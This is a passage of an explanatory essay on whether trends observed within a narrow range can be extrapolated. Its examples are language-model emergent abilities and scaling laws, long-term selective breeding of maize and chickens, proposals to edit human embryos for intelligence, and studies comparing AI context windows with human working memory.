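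Grouping therefore makes the threshold less sharp but probably doesn't remove it. A mind that could relate five variables might have little advantage on problems for which people already have good concepts and methods, but its advantage would be larger on new problems, where nobody yet knows what to group.

### Emergent abilities in language models

Researchers can study these questions in language models, whose size they can increase enormously. A model's size is its number of *weights*, the values that training adjusts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities.

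Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose that a calculation has ten steps and that a model's chance of getting a step right is the same for each. If the test gives credit only when all ten are right, the score is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
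| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, a model whose accuracy per step improves from 0.50 to 0.80 still fails almost nine times in ten. The much smaller improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 raises its success rate by about 55 percentage points. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous measures, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

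Their explanation works best when one can calculate the score people care about from a smooth measure, as in the ten-step example, but that isn't always possible. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a task in which models unscramble words. A partial-credit measure, based on the number of changes needed to correct the model's answer, improved steadily at first and then levelled off. It was only weakly related to whether the whole answer was right, so it would have been a poor basis for forecasting accuracy.

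Later experiments suggest that neither side was entirely right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of each size from hundreds of random starting points. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add the longer numbers and those that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they would see only the jump.

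The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone had not produced them. Models with a single layer of processing never learned the longer sums, however wide the researchers made that layer. When they varied the number of layers instead, highly successful models first appeared at three. High success therefore seems to become possible at three layers, but most models succeeded only at a much larger size.

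In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind sudden jumps in ability. They trained ten models at each of several sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and examined copies saved at many points during training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all the models with 160 million or more weights did. In each successful model, the probability of the right answer stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply.

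The rise coincided with a change in *attention*, the process by which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Some components had begun to focus on the earlier numbers that the task required. To test whether this caused the rise, Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns from the copy saved just after the jump into the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy then performed the task almost as well as the later one, with its weights unchanged. It already had most of what it needed, and the missing attention patterns had been limiting its performance.

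*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at learning from examples within a text, after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The improvement happened just as the models formed *induction heads*, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

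These studies used small models or simple tasks, so they do not show how many of the jumps in large models have similar causes. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions that larger models may become predictably better at using examples and following instructions, which would account for many abilities that appear to be new. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested. The evidence suggests that scoring explains some of the jumps from 2022 and a real change inside the model explains others.

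### Smooth scaling laws

Language models also provide the best example of a relation that holds over a very wide range. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that follows. With enough training data, loss falls with the number of weights N roughly as a *power law*, a × N^(−b), where a and b are constants. If b were 0.07, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 15%, whether the model started with a million weights or a billion. Relations of this kind have held over many orders of magnitude.

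A thousandfold extrapolation is therefore sometimes reasonable. But researchers established these scaling laws by training models across that whole range, and they could check with each larger model whether the curve continued. The people in the coloured-squares experiment differed by a factor of only 2.7.

Particular abilities can also change suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly even if thousands of abilities appear abruptly at different model sizes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models did some tasks no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value. This was true even with continuous measures, and models with the same loss performed about equally well whatever their size. Even with an accurate forecast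 of a future model's loss, someone would need to know the threshold for each ability to predict what the model could do.

Similarly, a larger human-like mind's average score on a wide range of problems might continue the human trend while its performance on one important kind of problem changed completely.

### Foreseeing a regime change

It is sometimes possible to predict a regime change before anyone has observed it, as Galileo showed with a rod that sticks out horizontally from a wall. Let the rod have length L and weight W, and let D be the heaviest load it can carry at its free end. The tendency of a weight to break the rod equals the weight times its distance from the wall, and the rod's own weight acts at its middle. At the breaking point, the total is therefore WL/2 + DL. A rod of the same thickness but length x weighs Wx/L, which gives a total of Wx²/2L from its own weight alone.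 Setting the two equal gives the greatest length at which the rod can support itself:

x = L × √(1 + 2D/W)

If a one-metre rod weighs 1 kg and can carry 12 kg, the greatest length at which such a rod can support itself is √25, or five metres. Someone who had never seen a longer rod could calculate this by loading the short one until it broke, but not by watching any number of short rods support their own weight.

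For his calculation, Galileo had to know what would fail, how the strain on it grew with length, and how much strain it could take. To predict a bottleneck in reasoning, psychologists would need to know the share of solving time that does not depend on storage, which they might be able to measure without enlarging anyone's memory. To predict a threshold, they would need to know how many variables a problem requires a mind to relate, and how quickly the number it can relate grows with its storage. They still disagree about whether storage, attention control or binding limits human reasoning, so they are not close to a calculation like Galileo's.

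Researchers have often understood a language model's new ability only after it appeared. Baherwani and colleagues found the missing attention patterns by looking inside models that had already acquired the ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an exception, a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Once researchers know that minimum, they can be sure that any model with fewer layers will fail.

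Rare successes can give some warning even when nobody understands the mechanism. If 2% of the models of a certain size learn a task, a researcher who trains one will probably see it fail, but one who trains a hundred has an 87% chance of seeing at least one succeed. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that successes become more common as size increases. Exceptional people might provide a similar warning. If a few could reliably interpret five-way interactions while everyone else guessed, that would suggest a slightly larger capacity makes such problems solvable. But there is no warning below the minimum size, where every model fails, and even the most able people would show no sign of a threshold far beyond the human range.

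Predicting a limit also requires assuming that the design stays the same. Galileo's rule applies to larger copies made of the same material in the same proportions, and engineers can change both. Amdahl remarked that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome a bottleneck, because if it were easy they would already have done so. He added that they had overcome one obstacle after another.

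## Selective breeding and gene editing beyond the existing range

Plant and animal breeders have moved some traits dozens of standard deviations from the starting population, often at a fairly steady rate. This is the best evidence that a pattern found within a narrow range can continue far outside it. Some writers conclude that gene editing could also move human intelligence far beyond its existing range.

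### Additive effects

Many places in the genome have two or more versions, called *variants*. A variant's effect is *additive* if swapping it for the alternative changes the trait by the same amount whatever other variants the individual carries. The effect can instead depend on the other copy of the same gene, which is called *dominance*, or on variants elsewhere in the genome, which is called *epistasis*.

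Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome affect a trait. Each has two equally common versions, and every copy of the favourable one adds one point. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent, so scores vary like the number of heads in 2,000 coin tosses. The average is 1,000 and the SD is √(2,000 × ½ × ½) = 22.4. Someone three SDs above average has 1,067 favourable copies, only 67 more than the average person. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 SDs above average.

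With n places, the maximum is √(2n) SDs above average, so it moves further out as the number of variants grows:

| Places | SD in points | Highest possible score, in SDs above average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 70.7 | 141 |

People differ so little because their favourable and unfavourable copies mostly cancel out. If the favourable versions are rarer, the maximum is even further above the average. At a frequency of one in five, the maximum for 1,000 places is 89 SDs above the average.

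Living people already carry every variant in this example. Only the combination is new, which makes this a case of hidden extrapolation. The prediction is right if the variants' effects still add up in new combinations, as additivity assumes. Predicting how a mind that held 3,000 squares would reason is a different kind of extrapolation, because no living person has a memory anywhere near that size.

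Within the existing range, there is good evidence that genetic variants affect human height additively. Hill (2010) reports in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* that none of the 44 height variants located by then showed any sign of dominance or epistasis. But Hill warns against inferring wholly additive effects from additive variance. If two variants interact and one is rare, nearly everyone lacks the rare one, so the effect of the other looks constant.

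A trait can therefore look additive within a population and behave quite differently outside its range. Suppose a trait equals g − 0.02g², where g is a person's additive score in SDs. A straight line would explain 99.9% of the genetic variance among people. At g = 3, the trait is 2.8, close to the line's value of about 3. At g = 44.7, where all 1,000 variants are favourable, the line predicts 44.7 but the trait is only 4.7.

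### The Illinois maize experiment

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began breeding maize for the chemical composition of its kernels. He started four strains from 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year he and his successors analysed the ears in each strain and planted seed from roughly the best fifth.

Winter (1929), in *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition*, reports that the founding ears averaged 4.68% oil (SD 0.41, maximum 6.0%) and 10.93% protein (SD 1.04). By 1924, even the ear with the least oil in the high-oil strain contained 8.4%, well above the highest founding value.

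Later figures come from Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, and, for low oil, from Leng (1961), in *Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize*. Dividing the changes by the founders' SDs gives the distance each strain moved:

| Strain | Founders | Later average | Generations | Change in original SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 22.4% | about 100 | +43 |
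| Low oil | 4.7% | 0.8% | 60 | −10 |
| High protein | 10.9% | 26.9% | about 100 | +15 |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 4.4% | 70 | −6 |

These SDs describe differences between ears, and each ear's figure is an average over many kernels. Single kernels vary more, so the changes would be smaller if measured in single-kernel SDs, but they would still go far beyond the original range.

Both low strains have stopped responding to selection. Oil cannot fall below zero, and most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant. Winter reports that in the ear with the lowest oil content on record, 80% of the kernels had no germ. The high strains had not reached a limit after more than a hundred generations.

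Dudley's main explanation is that many variants affect oil and protein, and the favourable ones were rare among the founders. Hill cites an analysis that found about 50 places in the genome affecting oil. None accounted for more than about 0.3 percentage points of the 17-point gap between the high and low strains, and their effects were essentially additive. This pattern of many small, additive effects is close to the worked example.

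But the founders' variants may not explain everything. Dudley thinks epistasis may have helped, because a variant that makes no difference in one genetic background can become important in another. Hill, in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* (2008), argues that such small populations must have lost much of their original variation by chance, so later gains increasingly came from new mutations. If either is right, adding up the effects of the founders' variants would not have predicted the final result, even with perfect measurements.

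### Effects on other traits

Breeders select directly for the trait they want, but anyone forecasting the effects of an enlarged memory has to predict a second trait, reasoning, from the first. The maize experiment shows how such a prediction can fail. In crosses between the strains, oil and protein had a small positive correlation, so a linear extrapolation would predict more protein in the high-oil strain and less in the low-oil strain. Dudley reports that protein rose in both over the first 70 generations. Better-fertilised soil may have contributed, since extra nitrogen raises protein, but the extrapolation was still wrong about the direction of change in the low-oil strain.

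Some of the gains came with a loss of starch. As oil in the high-oil strain rose from 16.1% to 22.4%, starch fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. Dudley concludes that it will be difficult to increase either oil or protein without losing starch.

### Forecasts of the maize results

Breeders can move a trait a long way without knowing in advance how far it will go. Leng compared the results with 12 forecasts that earlier researchers had made by extending trend lines, and at least nine were wrong. After ten generations, one researcher expected all four strains to level off soon, but three of them kept changing. After 50 generations, others made these forecasts for the 60th:

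| Strain | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| High oil | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| Low oil | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| High protein | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Low protein | 4.5% | 5.0% |

All four forecasts were wrong by more than chance would explain. After only ten more generations, the forecasts for the two high strains were off by about three times the original standard deviation.

Geneticists also have a formula for this purpose. The expected gain per generation is

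R = i × σ × h²

Here σ is the SD of the trait and i is how many SDs above average the chosen parents are, about 1.4 when breeders keep the best fifth. The *heritability* h² is the share of the variance that comes from additive effects, and so the share of the parents' advantage their offspring should inherit. Strictly, the formula applies only to the next generation, because selection can change σ and h². In the high-oil strain, Dudley puts the heritability calculated from the actual response at 0.50 in the first nine generations and 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. When Leng used the formula to predict ten generations ahead, only five of 24 predictions were reasonably accurate.

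A method based on the structure of the kernel worked better. Leng split oil content into the size of the germ and the share of the germ that is oil, and extended the trend in each from the 6th and 40th generations to the 60th. For the high-oil strain, this predicted that the germ would make up 26% of the kernel and be 50% oil. Multiplying the two gives 13.0%, and adding 1.9% for oil elsewhere in the kernel gives 14.9%. The actual figure was 14.8%, while the formula had predicted 17.2%. Leng made this calculation afterwards and for only two strains, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. But it suggests that knowing a trait's components can improve predictions more than having a longer record of the trait.

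### Chickens, cows and racehorses

Chickens bred for meat have changed even faster than the maize. Hill describes an experiment that raised a strain kept unselected since 1957 alongside a commercial strain from 2001. On the same modern feed, males of the 1957 strain weighed 641 g at 42 days, while males of the 2001 strain weighed 2,903 g. The SD of weight in the 1957 strain was probably around 10% to 15% of the average. If so, 44 years of breeding, at roughly one generation a year, raised the average weight by about 24 to 35 of the original SDs.

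The faster growth had drawbacks. By 42 days, 3.6% of the modern birds had died, compared with 2.1% of the older strain. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that muscle growth has outpaced the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen, which makes the birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. However, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* notes that rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure. Faster growth also tends to come with poorer reproduction, according to *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition*.

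Breeders can repair some of this damage once they notice it. Leg problems in birds got worse until companies began selecting for healthy legs. In a later comparison, 75% of birds from modern strains had good leg health, compared with 68% of birds from the 1972 strains they came from. Milk yield in dairy cows doubled over nearly 50 years, and roughly half of the increase was genetic, while fertility fell by about 1% a year. Cattle breeders have since given more weight to fertility and health.

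Genetic variation has not obviously run out. Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues (2023), in *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes*, found no overall decline in genetic variance in a commercial chicken population over 23 years. Growth rate may still have a biological limit. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that chickens growing as fast as their biology allows would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner than today's chickens, which take 34 or 35 days.

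Racehorses are a reason not to assume that every trait will respond to selection. Winning times in the Kentucky Derby have shown little obvious change since about 1950, and the record dates from 1973. Yet a 1988 pedigree analysis using standard additive methods estimated that thoroughbreds had improved substantially. Greyhounds show a similar pattern. Hill considers several explanations, including a physiological limit and a shortage of mutations that increase speed, and finds none fully convincing.

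A plant can store more oil in its kernels by growing a larger germ, but a horse running at top speed needs its heart, lungs, muscles and bones to work together at their limits. Reasoning may be more like running speed. If it also depends on many systems working together, the range over which the effects of genetic variants add up could be much shorter than the number of variants suggests.

### The argument about human intelligence

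The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence and that their effects are mostly additive. He estimated that if there are around 10,000, someone with the favourable version of every one might be roughly 100 standard deviations (SDs) above average. That would be an IQ of more than 1,000, though a score that high may not be meaningful. He pointed to breeding experiments as evidence that selection can shift a population's average for a trait by many SDs.

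In 2025, advocates of editing human embryos made a more limited proposal. They ranked variants by their estimated effect on intelligence and calculated the gain from changing the most useful ones. They first estimated that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points, then raised the figure to about 85 solely by correcting errors and revising their model. Nobody had edited an embryo in this way between the two estimates. A gain of 85 points is 5.7 SDs, and on a normal distribution about 60 of the world's eight billion people would be at least that far above average.

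In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Peter Visscher and colleagues applied similar reasoning to disease. They calculated that editing a relatively small number of variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of conditions such as coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia.

A common model of disease shows why a few edits might be enough. It assumes that *liability* to a disease, made up of many small genetic and environmental effects, is normally distributed across people, and that those above some threshold become ill. If 5% of people develop the disease, the threshold is 1.64 SDs above average. Lowering an average person's liability by one SD, to a level that about one person in six is already at or below, cuts their risk from 5% to 0.4%. Forecasts like this can stay inside the human range, but adding 85 points to an average person's IQ would take them to its extreme edge, and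 Hsu's 100 SDs are far beyond it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that many of the variants may not cause the difference in intelligence. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect can be associated with higher scores if it is usually inherited with one that raises them. Editing only the first would do nothing. Other variants may work through the family. For example, a variant that makes parents more attentive could raise their children's scores, but editing it into an embryo would not make that child more intelligent. The advocates reply that statistical methods can identify which variant in a stretch is probably the cause, and that their revised model subtracts an estimate of the family effects. Neither correction is exact, and published estimates of the family effects vary widely.

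The estimated effects are also likely to be too large, because variants chosen for their large estimates tend to be ones whose effects were overestimated by chance. If real effects and chance errors are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance, the chosen variants will have, on average, half their estimated effect, and a predicted gain of 85 points would shrink to about 43. The advocates' method already shrinks its estimates to allow for this. One critic argued that it doesn't shrink them enough, because it makes the correction within each stretch of DNA but not across the whole genome.

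Better data could reduce both of these problems, but another objection would remain even if every estimate were perfect. Some variants may adjust a brain setting that has a best value, as with the inverted U for dopamine. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 variants in the earlier example control one such setting, and that the average person is three SDs below the best value. Since nearly everyone is below it, the version of each variant that raises the setting will look favourable. The average person has 100 of the 200 possible raising copies, with an SD of 7.1, so about 21 more would reach the best value. Editing in the other 100 would overshoot it by 11 SDs and leave the person much further from it than before.

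How much this matters depends on how many settings there are and how far people are from the best value of each. A few hundred edits spread over hundreds of settings might overshoot none of them. The maize breeders' success is limited reassurance, because they wanted as much oil as possible and did not need the rest of the plant to work better.

Editing could also have side effects. Hill infers from the large number of genes affecting height that many of them must also affect other traits. In one experiment he describes, researchers bred fruit flies for more bristles for 80 generations. When they stopped selecting, the number of bristles fell sharply, because some of the variants that increased it also harmed the flies' survival or reproduction. Visscher and colleagues note that a variant can lower the risk of one disease and raise the risk of another. Advocates can leave out variants with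 known side effects, but data from people with an ordinary mixture of variants would not reveal a harm that appears only when hundreds of edits occur together.

One advocate accepts that the linear model must break down at some point, but cites Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player, as evidence that this point may be well outside the usual range. Bradley is 2.29 metres tall, about seven SDs above average. Researchers chose to study him because he does not have the pituitary disorder that causes many cases of extreme height, and they found that he carries a rare combination of common variants associated with height.

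Bradley's case shows that the effects of genetic variants can still add up at a height that hardly anyone reaches. But the researchers chose him because he was tall. They would not have noticed someone with an equally unusual set of variants and an ordinary height, so his case cannot show how reliably such a set produces extreme height. On a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 700 billion would be seven SDs above average, so his height also suggests that the usual model is not exact in the tail. The same advocate agrees that one case is not enough. He suggests testing whether genetic predictions become less accurate among people with very high or very low predicted scores, and looking for similar evidence in livestock.

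### One generation at a time

The high-oil strain moved 43 SDs in about a hundred generations, or about 0.43 SDs per generation. Each year, the breeders measured the new ears before deciding what to plant, so they never had to forecast more than one generation ahead. If gains had stopped, they would have found out within a few years. Plants that died or set no seed dropped out of the experiment, which removed many harmful combinations without anyone needing to understand them.

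Editing 500 variants at once would skip these checks. At the pace of the high-oil strain, a gain of 5.7 SDs would take 13 generations, or more than 300 years in humans. Editors could copy the breeders' method by changing about 40 variants at a time, for an expected gain of 6.5 IQ points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, they would need to compare about 85 edited people with 85 others, and wait for them to grow up before taking the next step. Maize breeders could also discard four fifths of their ears every year, including any that had turned out badly, which nobody could do with children.

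## Whether an AI context window is a larger working memory

Language models may seem to have far more working memory than any person. Some current models have context windows that hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The students in the 2019 study of matrix problems held 3.28 coloured squares on average, with an SD of 0.75. If a token counted as a square, a million-token window would be (1,000,000 − 3.28) ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3 million SDs above the human average. At the steepest human slope considered earlier, 0.63 SDs of reasoning for each SD of memory, such a model would reason about 840,000 SDs better than the average person.

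Nobody believes this forecast, and its method fails even for humans. People can repeat about seven digits, and counting each digit as a square would put the average person five SDs above the human average. The more important question is whether a context window and working memory are the same parameter. Language models have enormous context windows, but their reasoning is nothing like 840,000 SDs better than ours. This is a test of the capacity hypothesis only if the two parameters are the same.

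### How a context window works

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention gives every earlier token a score, s, for how relevant it is to the current position, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens j)

The model then uses the weights to average the information at those tokens. After the last layer, it produces one new token, adds it to the text and starts again.

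Text in the context window doesn't fade, and the model doesn't have to rehearse it, whereas participants in the coloured-squares task have to remember the squares after they vanish. But the model still has to work out which value belongs to which name, which of two values is current and which passages to ignore.

Longer texts can make this harder. Suppose that only one token matters, and that its score is higher than every other token's by the same gap. The table shows how much of the total weight it receives:

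| Other tokens | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

Real models combine many attention components and can learn larger score gaps, so these figures don't predict any model's accuracy. But they show that attention is divided among more tokens in a longer text. To give the relevant token the same weight in a text 100 times as long, the model has to widen the gap between that token's score and the others' by ln 100, or about 4.6.

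Writers disagree about what to call the context window. *Position* (2026), which argues for giving models a separate long-term memory, says the window corresponds to working memory. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* classes it with the scratch paper people use for arithmetic.

### Recalling digits and letters

On tests of simple recall, models do much better than people. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open models lists of up to 50 digits, and all six repeated them almost perfectly. Repeating the digits backwards was harder, and the smaller models became less accurate beyond 15 to 20 digits, but people can repeat only about five digits backwards.

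*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, from the small Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people repeated 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated 20 without an error. The models were also close to perfect on the other nine tasks, including one that required tracking who lived in which city as people moved around. However, the people had to answer after the digits had disappeared, but the models still had them in their context, so the models' task was closer to copying from a page.

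The six models with near-perfect recall were poor at choosing what to respond to. De Langis and colleagues showed them strings of letters such as BBCBB and told them to respond only to the middle letter. When the outer letters called for the opposite response, the models were right about 40% to 60% of the time, no better than guessing, while people are right 93% to 96% of the time. In a card-sorting game whose rule changed without warning, the models sorted 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, while people sort 70% to 80% correctly. The models did no better the longer a rule stayed in force. These results may underestimate the models, because they had to answer without writing out any reasoning and, as de Langis and colleagues note, may have had trouble identifying the middle letter.

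An early study, *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023), seemed to find a human-like limit. The researchers gave ChatGPT an n-back test like those in the training studies, with letters as the items. Performance fell sharply as n rose from 1 to 3, which they took as evidence of a capacity of about three.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found another explanation, which is that weaker models sometimes did the wrong task. They had models name the letter n steps back and judge whether it matched the current one. On the 2-back task, the weakest model named the right letter only 9% of the time, but it nearly always named the letter one step back. A stronger model started correctly and drifted into the 1-back task about halfway through. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and, after worked examples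 of increasing difficulty, 72% of the time at 10-back. Its judgements of whether the letters matched were 85% correct at 10-back, but always answering "different" would have scored 67%, because only 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches.

### Predicting failures from memory load

If models have a working memory that is separate from the window, problems that put more load on it should be harder even when the text is short. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests this with algebra problems. An expression such as (3 + 4) × (6 − 1) has two parallel branches, and a model has to work out both before it can combine them. All seven models were right every time with up to 12 branches, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 branches.

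Accuracy would fall more gradually if the models had an independent chance of error on each branch. If such errors reduced accuracy to 10% at 30 branches, it would already be about 40% at 12. The pattern looks more like a limit on how many values the models can handle together. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 235B failed at the same point, although the Qwen model has about 30 times as many weights. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes the limit to the design that all of these models share. But the test used only 14 problem sizes between 2 and 200 branches, so the models' thresholds could still differ by several branches.

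In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) propose that attention can carry only a limited amount of information from one part of the text to another, and they use this limit to predict which problems will be hard for a model. To decide whether a chain of links connects two points in a network, for example, a model has to combine information from all over the text. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini failed on fairly small problems that require carrying a lot of information between parts of the text, and succeeded on problems that require carrying little. Schnabel and colleagues also prove that, in their mathematical model of attention, breaking a hard problem into written steps can always turn it into an easy one.

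### Interference from earlier items

A patient's blood pressure might be 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone reading the log has to ignore the first two readings to report the current one. Psychologists call the disruption from outdated items like these *proactive interference*, and people with larger working memories tend to resist it better.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 quantities, in random order, and then asked for the latest value of each. With a few updates per quantity, all but the smaller models answered perfectly. Accuracy then fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled. At 400 updates per quantity, the largest models still did relatively well, but all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero. Most of the wrong answers were earlier values of the same quantity,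 although models under heavy interference also gave values that had never appeared.

The attention formula would produce a similar pattern. If the latest value has a fixed advantage over each outdated one, its attention weight falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of outdated values, at least in the middle of the curve. Wang and Sun did not test this explanation.

Adding updates also lengthens the text, so Wang and Sun ran a second experiment that kept the number of updates fixed and varied only how many of the 46 quantities the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two quantities but right less than 5% of the time with all 46, so the limit cannot be the length of the window.

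Telling the models to forget the earlier values made little difference. With 100 updates, it raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake question and answer that made the earlier updates look like a finished task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. Versions of the models that write out their reasoning did no better than ordinary versions in three of four comparisons.

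Wang and Sun suggest measuring a model's working memory by its resistance to interference. Across 30 open models, larger models resisted interference better (p = 0.005), while the length of the context window made no detectable difference (p = 0.886). The second result is weak evidence on its own, because about two thirds of the models had windows of between 128,000 and 131,000 tokens, and a narrow range can hide a relation, as with the high-scoring college applicants. The experiment with texts of fixed length is more convincing.

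They also contrast the models with people, whose recall levels off as outdated items accumulate. This comparison is about the shape of the decline. Most of the models would probably beat a person on this task, because someone who can hold three or four squares in mind could not keep track of 46 current values.

### Keeping a value without writing it down

In all these tests, the answer, or everything needed to work it out, is in the text. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, argue that a proper test of working memory needs a value that never appears in the text. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked whether it was a particular number, repeating this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. If a model had settled on a number before each question, its rates of answering "yes"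 to the ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, because they answered "no" nearly every time.

A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. It also answered "yes" to 7 far more often than to any other number.

In a second game, models had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stored object, but their controls suggest that this was not the main problem. When they named the object at every step, GPT-4o still finished only 21% of games. When they also gave it the correct order of all the objects, it finished 27.5%.

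The third test was a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, repeats them to make eight, and follows instructions to move some, set one aside and discard others. If it does everything correctly, the last number left matches the one it set aside. Of the 11 models with scores for answering directly, nine got a match in fewer than 6% of their attempts. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 145. Such models can follow the instructions once the numbers are in the text.

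The number game requires a person to keep one item in mind. A model that can take in tens of thousands of words but cannot do this does not have a larger version of the human ability. The failure may still reflect training more than capacity, since learning to predict text may rarely require a model to settle on a number without writing it down. All the models in the study date from April 2025 or earlier.

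### Tracking a running total

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, tested 18 models on sequences of changes. In one problem, Leo, James and Carol start with 15, 18 and 15 points. Carol gives Leo two points, and Leo then loses two and loses another three, which leaves him with 12. The models had to reply with a single number and had almost no room to write anything else. The table gives their combined accuracy:

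| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One change | 84.9% |
| Three, five or seven changes | 31.7% |
| The same problems with written steps | 88.0% |
| 100 changes | 0.8% |

Some of the low scores came from the limit on answer length. On the 60 problems with three to seven changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of room every time and got none right, but it got all 60 right when it had more room. GPT-5.2 got 56 right even under the strict limit. With 50 or more changes, though, no model was right more than 10% of the time, and most wrong answers to the longest problems were in the correct format.

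Another comparison shows that updating was a particular difficulty. Hou and colleagues rewrote some problems so that the changes affected other people, and the models only had to report values that had stayed the same. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 right in this version, but four when it had to apply the changes. GPT-5.2 got all 60 right in both versions.

These results don't show whether the models were failing to keep a running total, because the whole list of changes stayed visible and a model could in principle add them up at the end instead. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat their scores as equivalent to human memory scores.

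### Reasoning over long texts in 2026

The best models have become much better at using long texts. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that Grok-4.1 kept a score above 50 on tasks with up to two million tokens of context. At one million, Gemini 2.5 Flash was below 40 and the older GPT-4.1 below 30. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed more than 70% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of context, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96%. Every model's accuracy fell quickly as the context grew, but at longer lengths the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones.

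*ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Most lost a similar amount of accuracy each time the text length doubled, up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy dropped sharply in some models but not in others. Models that reason in writing before they answer started with higher accuracy and lost a smaller share of it as the texts got longer.

Length matters more when a question requires several facts. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that combine facts fell from 57.5% to 30.5% when the text was lengthened from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Its accuracy on questions with a single fact to find fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. The longer text would fill about 0.2% of a million-token window.

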